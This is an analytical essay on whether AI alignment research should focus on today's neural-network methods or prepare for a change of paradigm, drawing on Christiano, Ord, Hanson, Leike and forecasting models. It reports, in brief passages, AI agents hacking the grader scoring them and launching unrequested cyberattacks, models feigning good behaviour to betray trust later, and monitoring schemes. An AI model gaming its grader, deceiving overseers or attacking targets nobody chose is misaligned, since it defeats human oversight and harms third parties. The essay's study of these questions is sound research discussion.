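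A commenter thought that the least likely design should set the bound. If a field divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, the third design gets 20 percent of the work. If that design turns out to be the right one, the field can move everything to it, five times as much effort as before. Christiano replied that he meant the first marginal unit of effort, which goes to the most likely design. That unit's actual impact could be far smaller if the choice was unlucky, but the bound was about its expected impact. The commenter accepted this for a single person, but pointed out that a group would still spread its work to reduce the risk.

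Spreading the work costs a little more on average. The expected share of the group's effort that goes to the right design is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38,

so advance knowledge would increase the useful effort about 2.6 times. That isn't a good reason to wait either.

The bound is low here because there are only three designs, all of them known. Christiano had in mind large architectural choices within prosaic AGI, where he thought the possibilities were few. The bound can be higher for whole families of methods. If known methods have a 10 percent chance and the remaining probability is spread over ideas that are each less likely, the bound rises to 10. A group also cannot hedge by assigning people to a design that nobody has thought of. Soares's approach was meant for this situation.

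### Problems that come back

Christiano thought that even if people built something other than prosaic AGI, aligning it would very likely be similar in important ways, and would probably involve many of the same techniques and difficulties. He considered working with a concrete model one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone certain that at least one qualitative change was coming.

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts asked Paul Christiano what would follow if prosaic AI did not lead to powerful AI. *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports his answer that his solution might then be "totally useless", or might share subproblems with the solution people needed. He leaned towards shared subproblems because he thought that aligning expert systems would take a lot of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn, and that learning would probably play some part in powerful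 AI whatever other methods were involved.

His main proposal at the time, iterated amplification, illustrates what might carry over. A person uses copies of the current AI as assistants to judge work that would be too hard to judge alone. This is slow and expensive, so developers train a new AI to do well by those judgements, and the new AI assists in the next round. Christiano normally imagined the training step as machine learning, but suggested that something else might replace it. If an agent wanted only money, for instance, the overseer could check a random sample of its work and pay accordingly. He doubted, though, that the algorithm people finally used would look much like any version of iterated amplification he could write down in 2019.

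The natural reply is Gauthier's point that a problem can remain after its solution becomes obsolete, as happened when cars replaced horses. A researcher who has studied a problem once will understand it better when it recurs, but that is less useful than a solution that still works. Some prosaic techniques have outlasted the systems researchers first tried them on. Learning from human feedback, for example, moved from Atari games to chatbots, but the systems trained in both cases were neural networks.

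### If prosaic AGI cannot be aligned

Several MIRI researchers had a more basic objection, which was that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone had. If so, an early start on current methods would be a waste, however likely those methods were to lead to AGI.

Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem cannot be solved, because the proof has to rule out every possible solution, just as a proof that a computer system is secure has to rule out every possible attack. He thought no argument against prosaic alignment came near that standard. He also argued that if the problem was infeasible, people needed to know, because they could not expect to catch up on alignment after building the AI and would have to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. AI researchers would probably need very strong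 evidence before they seriously considered building AI some other way.

Christiano explained some of the optimism behind this in his AI Impacts interview. In his experience, cleanly stated problems about algorithms tend to be either impossible or solvable with moderate work. Few remain open after a decade of serious effort, although factoring large numbers is an exception. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance, while warning that all his numbers were "very made up". He thought MIRI would put the chance close to zero. So Christiano was doing theory himself, about systems that learn, rather than defending experiments against theory.

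A critic of both sides thought this way of dividing up problems would fail for alignment. Some possible programs are almost certainly both aligned and highly capable, so no theorem will show that they cannot exist. But they may take much more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many untidy reasons. Research could then go on for years without finding a solution or a convincing proof that there isn't one. This is a serious difficulty for Christiano's second answer, and he conceded part of it in the interview, saying that the messier a problem is, the more likely it is to just need a lot of work.

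The two sides also disagree about how much people can learn from weak systems. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* warns that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal, and that people cannot retreat to safe, weak problems. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and said Yudkowsky often confused the two claims.

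Alex Altair defended something close to the second claim in 2025. He argued that powerful agents do not exist yet, that the danger of creating one would outweigh what people could learn from it, and that existing models do not display the phenomenon that agent foundations researchers are trying to understand. Whether this is right depends on what the phenomenon is. In 2019 Christiano listed several things that he expected experiments to reveal as AI improved, such as how models generalize, whether they act nicely to win trust that they later betray, and whether they pick up knowledge that a simple overseer lacks and then exploit it. People can look for all of these in systems too weak to be a threat, but they cannot use such systems to check directly whether a model that behaves well while it is weak will still do so when it could overpower them.

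In MIRI's agenda for research on learning systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) similarly required solutions to work for machine learning systems much more capable than those of the time. A safety measure fails this test if it works only because the system has not discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. Work on current methods can therefore become useless even if the methods never change.

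Doubts about prosaic alignment are not necessarily a reason to work on theory instead. Yudkowsky has since said that he doesn't expect solutions on paper to work either, and that people should back off from AI and find ways to increase human intelligence first.

### A science of deep learning

A 2023 LessWrong essay tries to address the problem of growing capability. It compares agent foundations with the "science of deep learning", the empirical search for general principles of how neural networks learn, and grants the theorists' fear that techniques found by trial and error could suddenly fail as AI improves. Soares calls one version of this the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities leap ahead and the shallow habits that kept it well behaved stop working. Game-playing AI has made somewhat similar leaps in ability. *AGI Ruin* points out that AlphaZero overtook all human knowledge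 of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

Its author describes a trade-off between robustness and tractability. The more researchers assume about future AI, the more they can prove or test, but the more likely it is that one of their assumptions is false. The assumption that future systems will be like the language models of 2023 is too strong. Agent foundations often assumed only that future systems would be agents pursuing some objective as well as possible, which the author considers too weak an assumption to produce results. Assuming that future systems will be neural networks is a compromise. The author even considers this safer than assuming that a future AI will closely fit the theorists' idea of an agent.

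Working on current methods also reveals a problem that is easy to miss in a general theory of agents. When developers train a network to score well on some objective, the network may learn to pursue a different goal that happened to produce equally high scores in training. Inner alignment is the task of preventing this. The problem arises because developers search for a network that performs well instead of writing its goal into the program, so solving it requires knowing which networks the search tends to find.

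Research from Max Tegmark's laboratory shows how such a science might bear on sudden jumps. It found evidence that networks learn a sequence of separate skills, or "quanta", and tend to learn the most useful first. If that is right, a small and widely useful "core of intelligence" should appear early in training, so a network is unlikely to acquire it near the end and suddenly become much more capable. The essay called this a plausible hypothesis that needed more testing. Even if the hypothesis holds, a network could still learn a dangerous skill late, such as planning a long deception, because "useful" here means useful for reducing errors on the training data, and such a skill rarely helps to predict the next word.

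Other researchers doubted the programme for different reasons. One ranked the science of deep learning among the least valuable things an alignment researcher could do, below foundational theory, partly because several branches of academic machine learning were already trying to explain why deep learning works. Those branches have a long way to go. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that modern AI has progressed largely by trial and error and still lacks many of the scientific foundations of a mature discipline. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland gives alignment researchers a reason to join the effort anyway: every alignment technique now in practical use looks like an existing deep learning technique. If so, understanding how networks learn from data also helps to predict how those techniques will behave.

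A commenter on the 2023 essay offered what may be the best defence of agent foundations. The commenter argued that human values have to survive the change from people to neural networks as the most intelligent things on Earth, and then the change from those networks to whatever they build, which might be a hand-written search program or a network trained by the human brain's learning rule. A science of deep learning would help with the first change but perhaps not at all with the second.

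Christiano had already answered a similar argument in the AI Impacts interview. He said that choosing a successor was the next AI's problem. He argued that an aligned system somewhat more capable than people would know far more than they did about the methods available to it, and that after a few large improvements any advice from its makers would be obsolete. He hoped to leave it in roughly as good a position as people were in when they built it. MIRI wanted more assurance than that, and suspected that alignment might gradually break down from one generation to the next.

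### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind now bases its safety plan on much the same view. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list as their first assumption that the "current paradigm" will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They also think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach of measures that developers could quickly add to how they already train and run models. They leave foundational research out of scope because it could take many years, though they acknowledge that it might bring greater safety benefits.

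They defend the first assumption with six claims. Three concern whether current methods will keep improving:

1. Growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven progress so far.
2. All three could plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.
3. That growth will continue to make AI more capable.

The other three concern competitors:

4. Current methods have a large head start in investment and trained researchers.
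5. While they keep delivering progress, companies have less reason to fund alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows comparable promise.

The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be technically feasible in 2030. These figures suggest that neural networks will keep improving, but they are weaker evidence on whether another method will overtake them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs could push companies towards cheaper alternatives, and that history contains many paradigm shifts. Neural networks' head start would also matter little against a method as cheap to train as Byrnes thinks possible.

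They acknowledge what happens if the assumption fails. If current methods stop improving before they become dangerous, much of the research will lose its relevance, but so will the danger it was meant to prevent. If another method replaces them, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and the company will have to rethink its approach fundamentally, an admission that clearly supports Gauthier's argument.

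How likely current methods are to be replaced depends on what counts as a replacement. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: increasing computing power and data, using them for learning and search, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Their examples of rival paradigms are expert systems, which barely learn, and computer copies of human brains. The definition covers more than one family of methods, since many kernel methods would qualify if someone scaled them up. Most of the changes of the past decade would not count as a change of paradigm under this definition.

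Some of the plan's safety measures are nearly as general. Any system that learns from judgements of its behaviour needs those judgements to be accurate, so the plan relies heavily on AI to help people assess work they could not assess alone. Monitoring is similarly broad because it does not require the model to be a transformer. A lightweight system screens the model's actions and passes the most suspicious ones to a more careful, resource-intensive check. But the plan as a whole focuses on foundation models, which are large networks such as LLMs that developers train on broad data. It focuses on abilities these models acquire through gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects could satisfy much of the broad definition and still fall outside that focus.

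## The case for leaving later methods to later researchers

Soares and Christiano disagreed about what alignment researchers should study, but both wanted them to start early. Someone who believes that methods will change could instead conclude that most technical work should wait. If nobody can tell what the next method will be, the people best placed to make it safe are those who will be working with it. Until then, the useful thing to do is make sure that enough of these people will have the money and skills they need.

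### Ord on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord made this argument about threats to humanity's future in general. He compared the problem to nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to act on it. His example is a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk was more serious, that a different part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thought she couldn't be blamed for failing to foresee this, but she could have done more good by waiting until she knew more. A change of AI methods could waste her work in the same way.

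Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. One is what Ord called course setting, which means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. Another is self-improvement, such as education or better-run organizations, because the sooner it happens, the longer people benefit. A third is growth, which means using labour now to have more of it later, for example by investing money or persuading others to join. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast might collapse or neglect its values.

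He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He recommended putting more effort into these general tasks over the following decade and concentrating on direct research in the decades after that.

These figures depend heavily on when the danger arrives. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. A field that grows by 10 percent a year is about eleven times larger after 25 years, but 1.6 times larger after five. Ord's advice was therefore temporary, and his decade of capacity-building ended in 2024.

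Even in 2014, the danger might have come sooner than the experts expected. Suppose an hour of direct research now is worth 0.1 if the danger is distant and 1 if it is near, while an hour saved for later is worth 1 if the danger is distant and nothing if it is near. If s is the chance that the danger is near, direct research now is the better choice when

s + 0.1 × (1 − s) > 1 − s,

which means when s is above about 47 percent. On these numbers, someone who gives early arrival a one-in-five chance should still wait. But if early hours count ten times as much because the field is still small, as Christiano guessed, the first term becomes 10s and the threshold falls to about 8 percent. So the case for waiting depends at least as much on how crowded the field will be later as on how badly people see ahead.

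Theorists have another reply, which Ord called serial depth. Deep research may have to go through many stages in order, just as a skyscraper has to be built one storey at a time. If so, hiring a thousand people at the last moment won't make up for a late start. Ord was less certain about this than about anything else in the essay, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. MIRI's favourite precedents suggest starting much earlier, since Shannon's work on chess came more than four decades before Deep Blue's victory. But much of that gap was a wait for faster computers, which more theorists would not have shortened.

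Ord did allow for some early technical research. It could show whether a risk was credible, win the subject academic respect, and give a movement something concrete to organize around. These are reasons to do a little of it, even if none of the results would still apply after AI methods changed.

### Hanson on waiting for the systems

The economist Robin Hanson set a stricter standard for early work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort. But he wanted a special reason to use resources early, because people would know more later and would have more to work with if they saved. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 being told to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Unlike Ord, who was enthusiastic about building a movement, Hanson thought it crazy to build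 up a field long before anyone needed it. He also worried that decades of false alarms would teach the public to ignore the real one.

Hanson thought that most useful safety work consists of fixing problems in systems that exist. Engineers do analyse failures that never happen. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, consider everything that could go wrong, and every pair of things, but they have a particular design to examine. Hanson thought people almost never do this well from an abstract description. He thought a hundred people, perhaps even ten, were probably enough for general thinking about what might go wrong with AI.

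This challenge is more awkward for Soares than it first appears, because his examples of chess and computation show people working out in advance how to make a machine do something, whereas Hanson was talking about working out in advance how a machine will fail. The theorists' best example of predicting failure is probably Ring and Orseau's proof about agents that seize their own inputs. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them. This resembles the behaviour in the proof, but it does not show that the proof helped anyone prevent that behaviour.

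Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. After interviewing him with a colleague, Bergal (2019) wrote in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that these long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI. His second reason for expecting a warning was that innovation is not very "lumpy". He granted that if AI were to arrive in a single jump, at a random moment two centuries away on average, the half-percent chance of it arriving each year might justify preparing immediately. But he thought AI was much more likely to improve in many small steps, as locomotives had since about 1800, so people would see how far they still had to go.

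Hanson's timeline now looks too long. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. But Hanson's rule did not depend on his forecast. He wanted a small group of people to keep asking whether it was time to start, perhaps with a tracking system to help them decide. By that rule, it is now time to work on current systems, which are neural networks. Someone who followed Hanson's advice in 2019 and applied it again today would therefore agree with Christiano about what to study.

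Amodei makes a similar argument about a much shorter wait. He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment risks of that year's models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight". He was arguing against an early pause, not early research, and had been working on AI's risks since 2016.

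### Handing the research to AI

The later researchers may be AIs. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to align superintelligence within four years. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, describes the team's plan to first build an AI that could do alignment research as well as people can and be trusted to do it, and then have that AI work on whatever remained unsolved.

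Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, still favours this approach. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He argues that people need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They can check such a model because it works at their own level in their own field, and if humans could have worked out how to align superintelligence, the model can too. Christiano relies on a similar hope when he remarks that choosing a successor is the next AI's problem.

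The plan also answers the objection that human researchers might be too slow if the work is left until later. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that making superintelligence safe could take a lot of work and that people might have to do it fast. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on scarce humans, safety will fall behind. Ord wanted to spend decades building up a workforce, but a company with an AI that is good enough at research could make thousands of copies of it.

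In February 2025, Wentworth and the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt debated whether this would work, in the comments on Wentworth's essay *So you want to make marginal progress*. Greenblatt agreed that new methods would probably appear before wildly superhuman AI, if only because AI systems would be doing so much research by then. But he doubted that people would have, or need, a new method before AI could replace them at all intellectual work. If he is right, today's researchers only have to make the current method safe enough for the hand-over.

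Wentworth replied that whether the change comes before or after the hand-over should not be the crux. To hand over research safely, people have to be able to tell good work from what Wentworth called "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. They also have to make sure that the AI's more powerful descendants will be aligned. In Wentworth's view, anyone who can do both has already solved the core of the problem. People who can't do both may rely on slop that fails at the next change of method, which Wentworth called "a very plausible way for us to die".

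Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true of handing the work to aliens, or to another group of humans. Wentworth said it would end in disaster with aliens and depend on the details with humans. His answer about humans weakens the demand for a complete solution first, since people regularly leave research to successors without any guarantee about their judgement. It also means that a lot depends on how closely an AI researcher resembles a human colleague. Greenblatt's own estimate is hardly reassuring, since he thought careful use of current methods could reduce the risk from handing off to superintelligence to perhaps 25 percent, though he could imagine being persuaded that the figure was considerably lower.

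In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reach a conclusion close to Wentworth's, but their argument doesn't depend on AI methods changing. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. An AI trained to win human approval on such tasks will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to notice. Some of its mistakes will also be unlike a human's. For example, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

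They also worry about correlated errors. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time, but if they always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 10 percent. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would catch careless mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems.

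### What the first experiments found

Anthropic has begun testing parts of the plan. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

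However, when Anthropic tried the automated researchers' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had tried only one idea, with simple scoring, and thought these limits might explain the failure. But it also observed that the automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, so their methods may not work elsewhere. This is a small version of the failure Wentworth fears, and it happened even though both models were language models.

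In August 2026 Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported a second, more successful experiment, in which Claude found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic wrote that it "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors" once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans. As a trial, it had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released version.

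Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain in the full report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that they chose these problems partly because they had good benchmarks, which can establish whether a fix works without relying on fallible human judgment. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The experiment shows that the fixes carry over to larger models, but it did not test whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it does not show that they survive even a change of training recipe.

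### How much warning there will be

Ord's advice works only if people can see a danger coming in time to switch from building capacity to using it. Hanson expected problems to show up on a small scale first. Handing alignment research over to AI requires a period when AI is good enough to do the research but people can still check its work and stop it. Leike expects the automated researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models, which would give developers time to adjust their safeguards. But he warns that there may then be little time left to align superintelligence. According to the website Frontier Voices, OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

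The 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents is the kind of early sign Hanson expected. The agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, yet no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, the incident left a year or less to prepare, which is too little time for Ord's kind of growth and perhaps for most research by humans.

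Companies and governments could make that period longer. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without effective human restraint. Such limits would make it more reasonable to leave the work to later researchers, who would then have time to do it.

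No single date can settle how much work to leave for later. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how a group divides its work than for what one person does. A group can assign some people to work on systems that may be dangerous within two years and others to train researchers who will be ready in ten.

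Warnings about one method may also be of little use for the next. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like learner could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, and people who had been tracking the progress of language models might not notice until the change was under way. But by then they might have automated researchers good enough to study the new learner faster than any human team could. Leaving the work for later would then have worked, provided those researchers were trustworthy.

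## How often the leading method has changed

How much to prepare for a new method depends partly on how often the leading one changes. Karen Hao tried to measure this for *MIT Technology Review* in January 2019. Hao downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers posted by 18 November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal accepts them. Hao tracked which words the papers used from year to year.

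Among the hundred most common words, "logic", "constraint", "rule" and others from hand-built systems declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew the most. Hao placed this shift from hand-written rules to machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Mentions of neural networks began to rise sharply in the early 2010s. Mentions of reinforcement learning did the same a few years later, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo began to beat professional Go players.

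The data don't start until 1993, and Hao cautioned that arXiv papers are only a fraction of each year's research. Word counts also measure what researchers write about, which may not be what works best.

Domingos's forecast of another change in the 2020s relies on a longer history than the data cover. Hao lists the leading methods as neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. In Domingos's account, rival ideas compete until "a switch flips" and everyone converges on one. He did not say which would come next.

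The data begin too late to support the first three entries. They don't clearly support the next two either, because Hao describes steady competition among neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods in the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with one technique leading in each decade. Hao also mentions a brief peak for neural networks in the 1980s, which the list leaves out. The data do support the decline of hand-written rules and the rise of neural networks after 2010. The rest of the list may still be right, but it is based on what people in the field remember.

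*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) uses citations to compare the influence of symbolic AI and neural networks from 1935 to 2005. The researchers searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They found 65,522 papers on symbolic AI, using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", and 106,278 on neural networks, using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They measured influence by counts of cited publications, adjusted for the size of the database. They found that the neural approach led at first, symbolic AI overtook it in the early 1960s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

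That makes two changes, at different dates from Hao's. Hao has neural networks leading throughout the 1960s and not again until the 2010s. The dates differ partly because Cardon and colleagues did not search for Bayesian networks or support vector machines, so they can show that neural networks overtook symbolic AI, but not that neural networks were the leading method in 1995. The way their chart assigns dates may also matter. It begins more than twenty years before Rosenblatt's perceptron, so it presumably uses the dates of the works cited, not of the papers citing them. If so, every paper from the deep learning boom that cited a neural network paper from the 1990s made neural networks look more prominent in that decade than they were.

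### One, three or five changes

Hao lists six periods, each led by one method, in the 61 years from the perceptron in 1957 to Hao's data in 2018. By that count, the leading method changed five times.

Some of those changes are small. One could reasonably group the symbolic programs of the 1970s with the expert systems of the 1980s, since both ran on hand-written rules. One could also group Bayesian networks with support vector machines, which are different families but both learn statistical patterns from data. The three remaining changes are from early neural networks to rules, from rules to statistical learning, and from statistical learning to deep learning. A stricter count would include only one change, from hand-coding to learning.

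The simplest way to turn a count into a forecast is to assume that the yearly rate of change, r, is constant. It is then the number of changes divided by 61, and the chance of no change in the next t years is

e^(−rt).

| Changes counted, 1957–2018 | Yearly rate | Chance of no change in 10 years | Chance of no change in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five (Hao's list) | 8.2% | 44% | 19% |
| Three (close relatives merged) | 4.9% | 61% | 37% |
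| One (hand-coding to learning) | 1.6% | 85% | 72% |

The chance of a change within twenty years is 81 percent or 28 percent, depending on how someone groups the same events. Even Hao's list gives only a 56 percent chance of a change in any one decade, which is less than Domingos's confidence suggests.

Counting only one change is questionable, because the perceptron also learned its weights from examples. If neural networks led in the late 1950s, AI went from learning to hand-coding and back, which is two changes. The chance of no change is then 72 percent over ten years and 52 percent over twenty. A count of one assumes that perceptrons never led. That is defensible, since the hand-coded Logic Theorist is just as old, but it is another judgement that affects the estimate.

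Even with an agreed count of five changes in 61 years, there are too few events to estimate the rate precisely. If changes come at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average is 1.6 to 11.7 changes per 61 years. The chance of no change in ten years could then be anywhere from 15 to 77 percent.

The changes on Hao's list are also suspiciously regular. If changes happened at random, at an average of one per decade, a given decade would have a 37 percent chance of containing exactly one, and five decades in a row would do so less than 1 percent of the time. The regularity probably comes from the list's format, which names one technique for each decade and so has no room for two changes in the same decade.

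For someone choosing what to research, the useful count is the number of changes that would have destroyed most of the value of earlier safety work. Suppose the work will be needed in ten years and a tenth of its value carries over each time the method changes. At the rate implied by Hao's five changes, work on the current method keeps about 50 percent of its expected value. At the rate implied by one change, it keeps 86 percent. But a carry-over of a tenth is plausible only for the largest changes. A technique for finding contradictions among hand-written rules would have been about as useful for the expert systems of the 1980s as for the symbolic programs before them. If the average carry-over across all five changes were 60 percent, for example, the work would keep 78 percent of its value. Using a carry-over that fits each count therefore removes much of the difference between the estimates.

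### Lindy's law

The constant-rate model takes no account of how long the current method has already lasted. Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no natural lifespan, uses that and nothing else. If something has lasted a years so far, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

a / (a + t).

The median forecast is that the thing is halfway through its life, so it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The chance that it ends within the next year is roughly one divided by its age in years, and falls as it gets older.

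In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander 2026). He was answering people who say that LLMs can never become human-level AI, that a new paradigm is needed, and that the danger is therefore remote. Transformers were nine years old, so Lindy's law gives a median of nine more years until something equally revolutionary. The chance of going three years without such an advance is 9 / (9 + 3), or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of one within that time. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance within about five. He notes that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect to wait for human-level AI.

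Alexander treats these figures as an upper bound on the wait for a new method, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a new method to take effect quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

It may seem odd that age alone should predict anything. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect arises naturally even if the yearly rate of failure is constant, so long as nobody knows what the rate is. Suppose a forecaster begins by treating every possible rate as equally plausible. A method that survives for a years makes high rates less plausible, and averaging the chance of surviving t more years over the rates that remain gives

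∫ a·e^(−ra) · e^(−rt) dr = a / (a + t),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. The method does not have to grow sturdier with age. Its survival is evidence that it was sturdy all along.

The same calculation can take in earlier changes. If a forecaster starts from the same assumption and then sees n changes in T years, the chance of no change in the next t years is

(T / (T + t))^(n+1).

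Lindy's law is the case in which n is zero and T is the age of the current method, so it is the right formula for someone who thinks the earlier history of AI contains no evidence about the next change. If T is 61 years, the chance of no change in ten years is 40 percent with five changes, 54 percent with three and 74 percent with one. These figures are a little below the constant-rate ones. The two models differ mainly in which evidence they use.

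The rule also has a poor record where people know something about the subject. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and calculated an even chance that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later, within the predicted range. The physicist Carlton Caves, who recounts the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), doubted the rule. He collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age. Gott's rule gave Caves an even chance of winning each bet, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds, but Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports in a follow-up under the same title that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

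Gott reasoned that an observer is unlikely to arrive at a special moment in a thing's life. Caves accepts that about half of a random group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a particular 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on what people already believe about how long such things last, and Gott's rule is the best available only if they can identify no relevant time scale. People can identify one for dogs and, less exactly, for AI. For example, Shah and colleagues judge that training runs could plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.

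Lindy's law also has its own version of the counting problem, because someone has to say what is ageing. Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, and each gives a different answer for the ten years from 2026:

| What has to last | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step before answering (2024) | 2 | 17% |
| Learning from human feedback in chatbots (2022) | 4 | 29% |
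| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 47% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 62% |
| Neural networks (1957) | 69 | 87% |

The first two are training recipes, the third is an architecture and the last is a family of methods. Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. His nine-year median is therefore a forecast about architecture and doesn't measure the chance that researchers will abandon neural networks.

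### Methods that return and causes that change

The table's age of 69 years is debatable, because neural networks were out of favour for much of that time. If they are counted from AlexNet's victory in 2012, they are 14 years old, and their chance of lasting another ten years drops from 87 to 58 percent. Neither age is obviously right. Cardon and colleagues interviewed a computer vision researcher who remembers Hinton's group presenting its result in October 2012. In the researcher's account, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, whether these models differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

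That is one person's colourful memory, and AlexNet did use some newer techniques. But if LeCun was roughly right, the method that took the lead in 2012 was an old one. Such returns may be common. According to Hao, many of the techniques of the past 25 years originated in the 1950s, and some of the researchers guessing at the next method expected an older one to come back. Both formulas count a comeback the same way as an invention. The difference matters for safety research because people can resume their earlier safety work on a method when it returns.

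Both formulas also assume that the causes of change stay much the same, or at least that nobody knows how they are changing. There are reasons to expect change to become rarer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* warns that economies of scale may narrow AI research, because each new user of a technology can make it more attractive to the next. The head start that Shah and colleagues describe is an example, and support vector machines never had one nearly as large. Alexander's point about the number of researchers suggests that change will instead become more frequent. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and a rate based on 1957 to 2018 reflects little of either.

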